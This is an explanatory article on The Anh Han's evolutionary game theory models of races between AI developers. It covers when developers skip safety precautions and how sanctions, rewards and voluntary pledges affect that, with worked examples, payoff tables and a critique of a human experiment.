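# The Anh Han's game-theory models of AI races and regulation

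## Han's path to AI races and the method he uses

The Anh Han is a professor of computer science at Teesside University in Middlesbrough, England. He builds mathematical models of the competition between developers of artificial intelligence (AI) to study when they will skip safety precautions to get ahead, and which sanctions, rewards or agreements would stop them. He uses evolutionary game theory, the study of how strategies spread in a population when players copy those who do better. In a short introduction to the field, *Evolutionary game theory* (2023), Han traces it to John Maynard Smith and George Price, who in 1973 worked out the mathematics of contests between animals. Much of the work since then has been about why selfish individuals cooperate at all, which is the problem Han first worked on.

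Han studied computer science in St Petersburg and computational logic in Dresden and Lisbon, and wrote his doctorate at the New University of Lisbon under the computer scientist Luís Moniz Pereira. According to Teesside University, he received the degree on 11 May 2012 for a thesis on intention recognition, commitments and their role in the evolution of cooperation. He then spent two years in Brussels with Tom Lenaerts before moving to Teesside in 2014. Pereira, Lenaerts and Francisco C. Santos of the University of Lisbon became his coauthors on the first models of AI races.

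### How the method works

*Good Agreements Make Good Friends* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2013) set out the method, which the AI papers repeat almost unchanged. It starts from a payoff table, which lists what each strategy earns against every other. One example is the stag hunt, a standard game. Ten villagers hunt in pairs. Catching a stag takes two people and brings each of them 5 units of food. Anyone can catch hares alone, for 3 units. A villager who waits for a stag while the partner chases hares gets nothing.

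| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunts stag** | 5 | 0 |
| **Hunts hare** | 3 | 3 |

Each villager keeps one strategy for now, meets the other nine, and earns the average payoff from those meetings. Hare hunters always average 3. Stag hunters average more than 3 only when at least seven of the ten villagers hunt stag.

Now the villagers learn from each other. Every so often one of them looks at another, chosen at random, and decides whether to copy. The probability of copying follows the Fermi rule, a formula borrowed from statistical physics:

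1 / (1 + e^(−β × (the other's payoff − one's own payoff)))

The number β is the imitation strength. At β = 0, payoffs do not matter and a villager copies a neighbour with a probability of 50%. When β is large, villagers almost always copy a neighbour who earns more. A lone stag hunter earning 0 who looks at a hare hunter earning 3 will switch with a probability of 57% if β is 0.1 and 95% if β is 1. By chance, villagers sometimes copy a neighbour who does worse. They do not look ahead or work out a best reply.

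If players only copy each other, they all end up using the same strategy, and nothing can change after that. Modellers therefore add mutation, in which a player switches to a random strategy. They assume mutations are so rare that a mutant's strategy either takes over or dies out before the next mutant appears. The population then has at most two strategies at any time, and it moves from one uniform state to another.

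What matters next is the chance that a single mutant takes over, which the papers call the fixation probability. In a population of N players it is

1 / (1 + r₁ + r₁r₂ + … + r₁r₂…r₍N−1₎)

where each r compares two risks, that the mutant strategy loses a follower and that it gains one, at a given number of followers. Under the Fermi rule, r equals e^(−β × (mutant's payoff − resident's payoff)). If payoffs made no difference, every r would be 1 and any mutant in the village would have one chance in ten. With β at 0.1, a lone stag hunter takes over a village of hare hunters with a probability of 4.9%. A lone hare hunter takes over a village of stag hunters with a probability of 9.8%.

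These two chances determine the long-run share of each strategy. The village flips from stag to hare about twice as readily as it flips back, so it spends about two thirds of its time hunting hare. With three or more strategies, the same approach uses the transition matrix of a Markov chain, whose stationary distribution gives the shares. When Han reports that a strategy has a frequency of 80%, he means that the population spends 80% of its time with everyone using that strategy.

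There is a shortcut for telling which way a contest between two strategies will lean. Strategy A risk-dominates strategy B when A more easily takes over a population of B than B takes over one of A. In a large population this comes down to

π(A,A) + π(A,B) > π(B,A) + π(B,B)

where π(A,B) is what A earns against B. For stag the sum is 5 + 0 = 5, and for hare 3 + 3 = 6. Hare risk-dominates, although a village of stag hunters would eat 5 units each instead of 3. The stag would have to bring each hunter more than 6 before the direction reversed. Anywhere between 3 and 6, the villagers would all be better off hunting stag and will mostly hunt hare. Han looks for the same gap in AI races, where developers might all gain from taking care and carelessness spreads anyway.

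The inequality does not contain β, but the shares depend heavily on it. Raising β from 0.1 to 1 increases the share of time the village hunts hare from 67% to 99.9%. Keeping β at 0.1 but enlarging the village to 100 people, the population size in most of Han's papers, increases it to 99.5%. Han's choices of β vary widely. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2021) used 0.01 in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, while Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han (2023) used 1 in *Co-evolution of Social and Non-Social Guilt* and cited experiments with people in support. The two values differ less in effect than they appear to, because β multiplies payoffs and the payoffs in the AI paper are much larger. Still, the direction of a result in this literature is more reliable than the exact percentage.

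### From cooperation to AI races

Han's early work applied this method to the prisoner's dilemma. In its simplest version, each of two players can pay a cost c to give the other a larger benefit b. Each player does better by keeping the money, whatever the other does, but both end up better off if they both pay than if they both refuse. When the same pair meets repeatedly, tit-for-tat (cooperate first, then copy the partner's last move) can sustain cooperation, but a single mistake sets off a chain of retaliation.

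*Intention Recognition Promotes The Emergence of Cooperation* (Han, Pereira and Santos, 2011) proposed a player who guesses the partner's intention from how often each side cooperated and defected over the last few rounds. The player cooperates if the weighted balance of cooperation over defection is not negative. In some of the simulations, the player's own record carried a fifth of the weight of the partner's. If the memory covers two rounds, in which the partner cooperated once and defected once while the player cooperated twice, the partner's record cancels out and the player's own record makes the balance positive, so the player cooperates despite the partner's defection. Against a mix of unconditional cooperators and unconditional defectors, with few mistakes and weak imitation, the population spent 68% of its time with the intention recognisers, compared with 54% for tit-for-tat when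 it took their place. With more mistakes, stronger imitation and a higher benefit, the figures were 91% for the intention recognisers and 10% for tit-for-tat.

In *Good Agreements Make Good Friends*, Han and colleagues let a player pay to arrange an agreement before a single round of the dilemma, which removes the need to guess. If the partner declines, no game takes place. A partner who accepts and then defects owes compensation. Two kinds of free-rider can exploit this system: those who accept and cheat, and those who cooperate when asked but never pay to set up a deal themselves. With a benefit of 2 and a cost of 1, proposers risk-dominate both kinds, and plain defectors too, as long as arranging the deal costs less than about two thirds of a unit and the compensation is high enough. If proposers insist on splitting the cost of the arrangement, the limit rises to 2. Once the compensation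 passes a certain level, raising it further hardly helps. Punishing defectors without a prior agreement needed a penalty of about 14 units to reach the same level of cooperation at a similarly small cost, although punishment did better where agreements were expensive to arrange. Years later, Han again included the freedom to refuse in his models of safety pledges among technology firms.

Han then modelled institutions that take over part of the job. *Employing AI to Better Understand Our Morals* (Pereira, Han and Lopes, 2021) reviews models in which an outside body arranges and polices agreements for a fee. This leads to more cooperation than when players each draw up their own contracts, partly because it spreads the cost. The main finding of Han's 2022 paper on institutional incentives, which is also its subtitle, is that "ensuring participation is as important as enhancing compliance".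 *Evolution of commitment in the spatial Public Goods Game through institutional incentives* (2024) extended the approach to groups of neighbours who contribute to a common pot, and *Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives* (2025) extended it to players who need to match each other's choices.

Alongside this, and often with Pereira, Han studied which moral habits could survive among artificial agents that copy successful behaviour. An apology in these models is a payment to the wronged partner. Guilt is a penalty that an agent takes off its own payoff after defecting, and it requires no feeling. *Apology and forgiveness evolve to resolve failures in cooperative agreements* (Martinez-Vaquero, Han and colleagues, 2015) found that agreements survive even frequent mistakes if the apology payment exceeds a "sincerity threshold". *When agreement-accepting free-riders are a necessary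 evil for the evolution of cooperation* (2017) shows that if the payment is too small, free-riders exploit the players who propose agreements and take over. In a 2017 model by Pereira, Lenaerts and colleagues, guilt lasted only when agents reserved it for partners who were also prone to guilt. *The evolutionary advantage of guilt* (Cimpeanu and colleagues, 2025) put the agents on networks, where each meets only its neighbours. There guilt survived over a wider range of penalties, even when it was unconditional, because guilt-prone agents cluster and shield each other from exploiters. The review by Pereira and colleagues draws a lesson for machine ethics, the attempt to build machines that act morally: apology and prior commitment together produce much more cooperation than either alone. Han's *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) surveys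 this work along with low-cost ways of steering a network from outside, the regulation of AI, and games with random payoffs. For such games with two strategies, Han and a coauthor had found that the average number of balance points at which both strategies persist grows roughly as the square root of the number of players.

Han turned to AI in January 2019, when he, Pereira and Lenaerts set out a research agenda in *Modelling and Influencing the AI Bidding War* at a conference in Honolulu. They wanted to start with a simple model of a race in which each team chooses in every round whether to follow safety precautions or ignore them. They would then study what happens when more teams join, when teams misjudge the danger, or when some can move faster than others. After that, they would examine incentives. Teams might refuse to share knowledge with a careless rival or publicize its conduct so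 that it could not recruit, and they might help careful teams. An institution might open or close access to a shared pool of algorithms and tools. Since institutions are expensive to set up, they also wanted to know when pressure among the teams would be enough.

They did not simply reuse models of climate change or nuclear arms, because AI races distribute gains and risks differently. In a climate game, everyone suffers if the group misses its target. Nuclear powers are not generally in direct danger from their own arsenals. In an AI race, they argued, the winner gains a large advantage and the danger falls more on the team that took the risk. They had already found that when the prize was large, teams that always ignored safety dominated under a wide range of conditions. Reciprocity did not help as it does in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, because a team that starts out careful and retaliates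 later has already lost ground. They concluded that measures would have to act on the speed of development.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, funded this work through its 2018 grant round. Its project page, *Incentives for Safety Agreement Compliance in AI Race* (2023), lists the amount as $224,747. According to the abstract, the project would compare rewards with punishments, and peer pressure with institutions, to find settings that secure compliance "without undue restrictions that would slow down development". When the institute asked Han why he cares about existential safety, he answered in its profile *The Anh Han* that AI could pose risks to civilisation as a whole, possibly existential ones, if people do not develop it safely and regulate it properly. He describes no particular catastrophe, but adds that his models should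 help find the level of risk that society can accept without needless regulation. His answer fits a little awkwardly with the 2019 agenda, since a disaster that ends a civilisation does not fall mainly on the team that caused it. A second grant from the institute, for a workshop on modelling AI governance, began in December 2023, and a British research council has funded Han's work on evolutionary game theory under uncertainty since 2024.

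### Why model a race at all

In *To regulate or not* (2019), the preprint of the first full race model, Han, Pereira and colleagues justified the method by pointing out that nobody had easy access to data describing the AI race. They also invoked the Collingridge dilemma, from David Collingridge's book *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). The effects of a technology are hard to foresee until developers have done extensive work on it and people have widely adopted it, and by then it is hard to control. Before that evidence arrives, a model can at least show which outcomes are possible under stated conditions.

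It also lets a regulator test a rule before imposing it. Suppose the village elders fine every hare hunter. The sum for hare falls from 6 to 6 minus twice the fine, so any fine above half a unit brings it below 5 and moves the village towards stag, where everyone eats better. But if the elders have misjudged the value of stag and a shared one brings each hunter only 2 units, a fine above 2 would still move the village towards stag, and everyone would then eat 2 units instead of 3. In a similar check on AI races, Han and his coauthors simulated a rule that sanctions every developer who takes risks. Han reports that the rule stifled beneficial innovation wherever the gain from speed outweighed the danger.

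Han concedes that a regulator still has to estimate how much risk a careless developer runs and how much it gains, and that the data for these estimates are usually missing early on. This is the weak point in his argument, because the lack of data that makes modelling attractive also makes it hard to act on the model. Without data, the method can only produce conditional statements, such as that regulators should sanction developers above a certain level of risk and leave them alone below it. Han proposes to get around this by letting developers choose whether to sign a safety agreement and punishing only those who sign and then break it.

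## The 2020 race model and its test with human players

Han and colleagues published the full version of their race model in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2020. It describes developers who compete to be the first to dominate some field through AI. The argument holds even if no such race exists yet, because developers who believe that their rivals are racing will race too, and so create one.

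### The rules

Two developers race to complete W steps. In every round, each chooses to be safe or unsafe. A safe developer pays a cost c and completes one step, while an unsafe developer pays nothing and completes s steps, where s is the speed advantage. Both also sell products, earning a total of b per round, which they divide in proportion to their speed. Whoever finishes first takes the prize B, or they split it if they finish together.

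An unsafe developer risks a setback that wipes out all its gains. A developer that is always unsafe faces this setback with probability p_r, and one that is unsafe half the time faces half that risk. The model also includes a simple form of regulation, in which an unsafe developer may be caught in each round. A developer that is caught earns no income for that round but stays in the race.

Developers follow one of three strategies: always safe, always unsafe, or conditionally safe, which means starting safe and then copying the rival's last move.

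Under these rules, developers can move faster only by skipping precautions. Han and colleagues justify this by noting that meeting safety requirements and obtaining ethical approval take time and effort. But developers also gain speed from better researchers or more computing power. If a safe developer is already more than s times as fast as its rival, the rival cannot win by skipping precautions, but the model does not include such a leader.

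### The short race

In a short race, the prize per round is much larger than the income per round. One example has a safety cost of 1, a round income of 4, a speed advantage of 1.5, 100 steps, a prize of 10,000 and no detection. Two safe developers finish together after 100 rounds and get 5,000 each, or 50 per round. Each also earns 2 per round from its products and spends 1 on safety, for a net payoff of 51 per round.

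Two unsafe developers finish in about 67 rounds, so each one's half of the prize is worth 75 per round, or 77 with the income of 2. If the setback probability is 60%, they keep this only 40% of the time, and the average falls to 30.8. An unsafe developer facing a safe one takes the whole prize and most of the income, for a total of 152.4 per round, which the same setback risk reduces to about 61. The safe developer gets no prize and is left with 0.6 per round.

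| Setback probability | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against safe | Safe against unsafe | Zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 51 | 61.6 | 121.9 | 0.6 | Innovation |
| 60% | 51 | 30.8 | 61.0 | 0.6 | Dilemma |
| 90% | 51 | 7.7 | 15.2 | 0.6 | Compliance |

Two thresholds separate the three zones. To find them, ignore the round income, which is tiny next to the prize. Two safe developers then earn B/2W each, and two unsafe ones earn (1 − p_r) × sB/2W. Safety is better for the pair when 1 is greater than (1 − p_r) × s, that is, when

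p_r > 1 − 1/s

The other threshold marks where safety spreads by imitation. It comes from the risk-dominance rule. A safe developer earns B/2W against its own kind and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer earns (1 − p_r) × sB/2W against its own kind and twice that against a safe one, three shares in all. Safe development therefore takes over more easily when

p_r > 1 − 1/(3s)

The condition is the same for conditionally safe developers, who retaliate too late to win the prize.

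With a speed advantage of 1.5, the thresholds are 33% and 78%. The innovation zone is below 33%, where developers are unsafe and earn more that way. The compliance zone is above 78%, where they are safe and earn more that way. In the dilemma zone between them, developers end up unsafe even though they would all earn more if they were all safe. Han and colleagues argue that in a short race, a regulator should push for safety only in the dilemma zone. Doing so in the innovation zone would be over-regulation, and in the compliance zone it would change nothing. A larger speed advantage raises both thresholds, to 67% and 89% when the advantage is 3.

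The lower threshold depends on measuring payoffs per round. Unsafe developers win the same prize of 10,000 as safe ones, but sooner, and the model treats them as if they could keep earning at the same rate in the rounds they save. Over the whole race, two unsafe developers would each get 5,133 before accounting for setbacks, and two safe ones would each get 5,100. By that measure, even a 1% chance of a setback would make safety the better choice for both. So the innovation zone is large only if reaching the goal earlier is very valuable in itself. The model assumes that it is, which may be true of a medical technology.

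The model also assumes that safe work never fails, but this assumption matters less. If safe developers also lost everything 10% of the time, the thresholds would rise only from 33% to 40% and from 78% to 80%.

It matters much more whose welfare is counted. Developers' welfare is the average payoff of the developers, so it leaves out harm to anyone else. At a setback probability of 20%, two unsafe developers together earn about 21 more per round than two safe ones, but they also suffer 0.4 setbacks on average. If each setback harmed outsiders by more than 53 per round, roughly what one safe developer earns, the harm would outweigh the unsafe developers' extra earnings.

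Han and colleagues reply to part of this objection with a version in which a setback also destroys some or all of the rival's payoff. The thresholds for the short race do not change, because a safe developer facing an unsafe one has only 0.6 to lose, as the table shows. The added damage affects only the rival, so this version does not address accidents that hurt the public.

### Does a population of imitators resemble a few laboratories?

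The model has 100 developers copying one another, while the real competition at the frontier is among a handful of laboratories that plan ahead. This difference doesn't matter in the example up to a setback probability of about 67%, because an unsafe developer earns more than a safe one whatever its rival does, so calculation and imitation lead to the same choice. Above 67% the race becomes a stag hunt, in which each of two developers does best by matching what it expects the other to do, so both could end up safe or both unsafe. With imitation, the outcome switches from unsafe to safe at 78%. Han and colleagues found the same zones with imitation strengths from 0.001 to 0.1, but this does not show that imitation is the right way to choose between the two outcomes.

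Published criticism of the model is scarce, and other researchers mostly cite it or build on it. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), starts from different assumptions and leaves Han's model out of its survey of earlier work. It models two forward-looking firms that can change speed at any moment. A safety threshold rises at a steady rate, and whenever the more advanced firm is above it, both firms risk a disaster that permanently ends their profits.

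When the disaster risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium of the kind Fudenberg and Koh mainly study, in which firms respond to their current positions. When the risk is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the firms can sustain a slower pace without a regulator. In between, both racing and restraint are equilibria. Faster progress in safety and more patient firms favour restraint, while a delay before a firm can see its rival's internal progress makes restraint harder. These three ranges resemble Han's three zones, but in the middle one Fudenberg and Koh's firms can reach a safe outcome that the players in Han's model, who imitate one another, usually miss. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model have more reason to hold back because a disaster hits both and each can respond to what the other does.

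### Long races and crowded races

If the race in the example takes a million steps and the prize stays at 10,000, the prize is worth only 0.01 per round, so the round income decides the outcome. Two unsafe developers earn 2 each per round before any setback, while two safe ones earn 1 each because precautions use up half their income. Safety is better for the pair only when the setback probability exceeds 50%, but conditionally safe developers can take over once it reaches 25%. A developer who takes precautions in the first round while its rival doesn't, and then retaliates, has lost almost nothing, so the threat of retaliation works as it does in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

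Between 25% and 50%, the dilemma is reversed. Developers mostly act safely, although they would earn more if they all took risks. Han and colleagues conclude that a regulator should encourage risk-taking in this range, for instance by monitoring less.

The 25% figure rests on a questionable entry in the paper's payoff table. Against an always unsafe rival, a conditionally safe developer is unsafe in every round after the first, yet the table assigns it no setback risk. If it ran the same risk as its rival, it would take over only above 50%, which is also where safety becomes better for both, so the reversed dilemma would vanish. The threshold also rises to 50% in the paper's own variant in which a setback ruins both developers.

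Detection produces a reversal that does not depend on this entry. In a long race, detection is a serious penalty because it takes away round income, which matters most there. If the chance of detection is 50% per round, always safe developers risk-dominate unsafe ones at any setback probability, even though unsafe development earns developers more when the setback probability is below 33%. In a short race, detection hardly matters because an unsafe developer can lose some round income and still collect the prize.

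More competitors make the short race worse. With N developers, the upper threshold becomes

p_r > 1 − 1/(N × H_N × s)

where H_N is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on up to 1/N. For two developers this gives the earlier formula. For five, H_N is about 2.28 and the threshold rises from 78% to 94%. One unsafe developer is enough to deprive all the safe ones of the prize, and the more developers there are, the likelier it is that at least one will be unsafe. The lower threshold stays at 33%, because a group that acts alike splits the prize equally whether it is safe or not. The dilemma zone therefore covers most of the range.

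Han, Pereira and Lenaerts (2021) told the public in *AI developers often ignore safety in the pursuit of a breakthrough*, an article for The Conversation, that "AI sprints" need regulating first and "AI marathons" less urgently. They left out their model's finding that some sprints fall in the innovation zone, where regulation would do harm.

The authors acknowledge other gaps. Unsafe work in the model never slows the race, although a scandal might cost developers public trust and delay everyone. The model also treats artificial general intelligence as the prize of a single race, when it may require solutions from several races of different lengths.

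### The experiment

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) reports how people behave in such a race. The experiment paired participants recruited online, and each played a company. The payoffs per round were those of the example above: 1 each if both players were safe, 2 each if both were unsafe, and otherwise 2.4 for the unsafe player and 0.6 for the safe one. A safe choice moved a player one step and an unsafe choice 1.5 steps. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, for an expected length of nine rounds. The player who had gone further by the end won 100 units, worth £2.

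The researchers changed two rules. Only a winner, or both players in a tie, could suffer a setback. Both players also stayed in the race for the same number of rounds, so being unsafe did not bring the prize sooner. As a result, two safe players do better than two unsafe ones once the maximum setback risk passes 13%, compared with 33% under the 2020 model's rules.

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered their main hypotheses. They expected people to make fewer unsafe choices when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected people's appetite for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict unsafe choices. The data supported neither hypothesis. Among the 338 participants in the main analysis, 56% of choices were unsafe at both levels of risk.

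This result is hard to reconcile with the theory. In the 2020 model, the population switches from mostly unsafe to mostly safe at 78%, which puts the 60% condition in the dilemma zone and the 90% condition in the compliance zone. The theory also predicts a switch between the two conditions under the experiment's new rules. If players are either always safe or always unsafe, risk dominance puts it at about 66%. But people did not behave any differently at 90% than at 60%.

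After seeing this, the researchers added a third condition with a maximum risk of 10%. Unsafe choices rose to 64%, which differed significantly from the other two conditions in simple comparisons. But the researchers recruited these participants later, and 69% of them were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% condition and 43% in the 90% condition. The difference is no longer significant in the regressions, which control for nationality and allow for the fact that paired players influence each other.

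The paper's positive findings come from exploratory analysis. After a safe choice, a player's odds of choosing unsafe next were about 1.9 times as high if the rival had just been unsafe. But in the preregistered type of regression, which gives each pair its own baseline, the figure falls to 1.3 and is just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057). Some of the apparent retaliation may reflect pairs in which both players were careless throughout.

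The evidence for the claim in the title is even weaker. After rounds in which both players had been safe, players who were behind were more likely to be unsafe than players who were ahead, but this result is significant in only one of the two main specifications. After a player's own unsafe move, being behind was instead associated with a lower chance of being unsafe. In the simpler regressions that do not separate these situations, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to be unsafe. Fernández Domingos and Han caution that none of these associations shows what caused a player's next choice.

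They then built an evolutionary model of the experiment with four strategies, three of them from the 2020 model. The fourth starts unsafe and then copies the rival, because many participants had started unsafe. Against a rival who is always safe, this player is unsafe once, takes a half-step lead and keeps it to the end. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, the player can win the whole prize this way with only a 10% risk of a setback. Always playing safe is therefore never an equilibrium in this game.

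The 2020 model has the same weakness, but it doesn't show because the model includes only a few strategies. In its 100-step race, a developer who was unsafe in just two rounds would beat an always safe rival, with a setback risk of less than 2% even when p_r is 90%. Safety in the compliance zone therefore depends partly on the assumption that developers cannot choose to be unsafe in only a few rounds.

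With strong imitation, the four-strategy model predicts mostly unsafe play at 10% and 60% and almost none at 90%. To match what people did, Fernández Domingos and Han had to reduce the imitation strength to 0.01 and have players switch to a random strategy 5% of the time. At that strength, a player has only a 62% chance of copying someone who earns 50 units more. If the four strategies were equally common, half of all choices would be unsafe, which is not far from the observed 56% to 64%. A good fit at these settings therefore only weakly supports the theory. The experiment also did not test imitation itself, because each participant ran a single race and had no chance to copy a more successful player.

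*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a study in which language models play the same race, uses the four-strategy model more cautiously. Prompted language models are not an evolving population either, so the study takes only a rough expectation from the four-strategy model: play should shift from always unsafe at 10% to an unsafe start at 60% and a safe start at 90%.

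## Punishment, rewards and binding pledges

In their 2021 paper on incentives, Han and colleagues asked whether developers in the dilemma zone of the 2020 race model could make safety advantageous by changing each other's speed. A safe developer can slow an unsafe rival by reporting it to the authorities or the media, or by refusing to work with it. It can also speed up a safe rival by sharing knowledge or staff. Both actions also slow the developer that takes them.

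### When punishment works

A punisher in this model always takes safety precautions. Once it has seen a rival skip them, it reduces the rival's speed by a fixed amount and its own by another fixed amount. In the short race from the 2020 model, a safe developer moves at speed 1 and an unsafe one at 1.5, so a penalty of 1 leaves the violator at 0.5. If imposing that penalty slows the punisher by 0.3, it continues at 0.7 and wins, but if it slows the punisher by 1, the punisher stops and the violator wins.

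| Penalty | Cost to punisher | Punisher's speed | Violator's speed | Winner | Setback probability above which punishers take over more easily |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 1 | 1.5 | Violator, after 67 rounds | 78% |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | Violator, after 198 rounds | About 60% |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | Below 0 | 0 | Nobody | About 33% |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 | Punisher, after 142 rounds | Any |

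The last row follows from the payoff formulas in the paper's appendix. A punisher who wins after 142 rounds earns about 71 per round, and two punishers who meet earn 51 each, like any safe pair. The violator earns less than 2 against a punisher and at most 77 against another unsafe developer. The risk-dominance rule adds each strategy's two payoffs, which gives about 122 for the punisher and at most 79 for the violator, even if unsafe work never causes a setback. In general, a punisher who can still make progress wins if punishment slows the violator more than it slows the punisher, by a margin greater than the violator's original lead in speed, which is 0.5 here.

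A penalty can still help even if it greatly harms the punisher. In the second row the violator wins, but so slowly that the prize is worth about 50 per round to it instead of 150. In the third row neither developer ever finishes, yet punishers take over throughout the dilemma zone because they never use this ruinous sanction on each other. Han and colleagues contrast this with ordinary cooperation games, where punishment helps only if it harms the punisher much less than the target.

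The penalty that puts little burden on punishers suppresses unsafe development at every setback probability, including those where doing so is harmful. At 20%, in the innovation zone, punishers displace unsafe developers even though everyone's income falls as a result. This over-regulation is incomplete because punishers and ordinary safe developers earn the same when nobody is unsafe. The population can therefore drift from punishers to safe developers who never punish, and then unsafe developers return.

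### Why rewards do less harm

A rewarder speeds up every safe rival. Suppose helping lowers its own speed by 0.3 and raises the rival's by 1. Two rewarders then move at 1.7 each, faster than an unsafe developer and without the danger. But a rewarder that meets an ordinary safe developer gets no help in return. It slows to 0.7, while the rival moves at 2 and wins the prize. Ordinary safe developers therefore always displace rewarders.

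Rewarders do better against unsafe developers than ordinary safe developers do, as long as the help adds more speed than it costs. They take over more easily when

p_r > 1 − (1 + speed added − cost) / (3s)

which is 62% in this example instead of 78%. The population then moves in a circle, from unsafe developers to rewarders, to safe developers who accept help without returning it, and back to unsafe developers. Rewarders are rare at any moment, but they give safe developers a way in.

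In the innovation zone, unsafe developers displace safe ones so easily that unsafe development remains the norm. Rewards avoid over-regulation there because rewarders do not last. Han and colleagues count this as the desired outcome, but it does not give the highest payoffs in the model. In the example, two rewarders would each earn about 86 per round, more than two unsafe developers could earn even with no setbacks.

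In the dilemma zone, punishment reduced unsafe development at least as well as rewards did, except when helping another developer slowed the helper a lot but sped up the recipient far more, such as a loss of 1.5 for a gain of 3. When developers could either punish or reward, punishers displaced rewarders, and the result was similar to that of punishment alone. Han and colleagues recommend rewards while a technology's risk is unknown, and strong sanctions where the risk is clearly high, as with new aircraft or medical products.

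### Pledges that bind only those who make them

In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021), Han, Lenaerts and colleagues looked for a sanction that a regulator could use without first measuring the risk. In their model, which has five strategies, each of two developers can pledge before the race to act safely in every round. The pledge takes effect, and violations can be penalized, only if both developers make it.

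| Strategy | Pledges? | If both pledge | If either refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punishing pledger | Yes | Safe, and punishes a violation | Unsafe |
| Lenient pledger | Yes | Safe, but never punishes | Unsafe |
| Cheat | Yes | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Open refuser | No | – | Unsafe |
| Safe refuser | No | – | Safe |

Open refusers prevailed in the innovation zone, where the probability of a setback was low. Punishing pledgers prevailed in the lower part of the dilemma zone, and safe refusers prevailed in its upper part and in the compliance zone. Developers were therefore mostly unsafe where unsafe development benefited them most, and mostly safe elsewhere. Cheats could survive when punishing them slowed the punisher as much as it slowed the cheat.

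Open refusers escape punishment, but they gain nothing from the pledgers' caution. A pledger whose rival refuses skips precautions too, so the two end up in an unsafe race worth 77 × (1 − p_r) per round to each. An open refuser earns the same against another open refuser. Two pledgers earn 51 each, if pledging costs little. By the risk-dominance rule, pledgers take over more easily when

51 + 77 × (1 − p_r) > 2 × 77 × (1 − p_r)

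This simplifies to 51 > 77 × (1 − p_r), or a setback probability above about 34%. Above the same threshold, two safe developers earn more than two unsafe ones. Pledges therefore spread exactly when safety is better for the pair, without anyone needing to work out which zone the race is in.

Punishment is needed only against cheats, and the earlier arithmetic on speeds applies. If punishment slows the cheat by 1 and the punisher by 0.3, punishing pledgers have the advantage at any setback probability. If it slows both by 1, cheats have the advantage when the setback probability is below about 60%. Pledgers who don't punish are another weakness, because they earn as much as punishing pledgers while everyone keeps their word. They can therefore spread by chance, and cheats can then exploit them.

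The payoffs do not obviously explain why safe developers who refuse to pledge prevail when setbacks are very likely. Pledgers who punish act unsafely towards these refusers and take the prize. At a setback probability of 90%, such a pledger earns about 15 per round and the safe refuser 0.6, which should favour pledgers unless pledging is expensive. Which type prevails matters little for safety, because developers in a population of either type act safely towards each other.

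In a second version, an outside body such as the European Union or the United Nations imposes the penalty, and no developer gives up speed to punish. The model assumes the outside body's work costs nothing. Sanctioning every unsafe developer again led to over-regulation in the innovation zone. Sanctioning only those who broke a pledge avoided this and still made the dilemma zone safer. A penalty of 0.5, which only slows a violator to the speed of a safe developer, produced less over-regulation but also less safety in the dilemma zone.

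### What the pledge result requires

The result depends on pledgers being willing to act unsafely when a rival refuses to pledge. Han and colleagues found similar outcomes in a variant where lenient pledgers stayed safe even after a refusal, but punishing pledgers still became unsafe. If punishing pledgers stayed safe too, an open refuser could beat them to the prize without being punished, and the threshold would return to 78%. A company that pledged safety would therefore have to abandon it whenever its rival declined to join. In a larger race with a pledge that needed everyone's agreement, a single refuser would release all the others from it. Han and colleagues leave pledges among more than two developers to future work.

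Pledgers must also be able to see violations and punish them. In the model, a punisher notices an unsafe choice by the next round, and a penalty of 1 cuts the violator's speed by two thirds. Han and colleagues suggest that legal contracts could make pledges binding, probably with an international institution to enforce them. They distinguish this from soft law, meaning codes and guidelines that governments cannot directly enforce.

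Companies' actual pledges have been closer to soft law. In 2025, Wang, Huang and colleagues used public disclosures to score 16 companies on eight voluntary commitments made to the White House in 2023. The average score was 54%, and OpenAI scored highest at 83.3%. In another version of the study, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, the average score for securing model weights, the files that contain a trained model, was 17%.

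Reputation might replace some formal enforcement. Krellner and Han (2023) show in *Words are not Wind* that it can prevent free-riding if players judge each other only by what they do after a joint commitment. Keeping a commitment builds trust, and players can choose whom to commit with. But others must still see what a player did, and an AI developer cannot choose its rivals as it might choose its partners.

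The claim that nobody needs to know the risk also depends on the model's assumption that developers compare average payoffs, which already include setbacks. If disasters are rare, or the first has not happened yet, an unsafe developer looks successful, and others will copy it even where pledging would be better for them.

Nor does the pledge protect the public where developers gain by refusing it, since the model still counts only developers' welfare.

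### Technology firms that gain by choosing differently

Agreements are easier to sustain when the parties can share the gains. Ogbo, Elgarig and Han (2020), in *Evolution of Coordination in Pairwise and Multi-player Interactions via Prior Commitments*, modelled two firms choosing between a high-benefit and a low-benefit technology. In one example, a firm that adopts the high-benefit technology alone makes a profit of 5, while its rival makes 1 from the low-benefit one. If both choose the high-benefit technology, they split the market benefit and make 2 each. Their combined profit is 6 when they choose differently and 4 when both choose high, but neither wants to be the firm that makes 1.

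A payment solves this. Suppose one firm spends 1 on arranging a deal, adopts the high technology and pays the other 1.5 to adopt the low one. Each ends up with 2.5, compared with 2 without a deal. Firms that propose such fair deals risk-dominate all others, provided that arranging a deal costs less than 2 and the penalty for breaking it is high enough. If arranging a deal costs 1, a penalty of just over 0.25 is enough, because a firm gains little by breaking its word.

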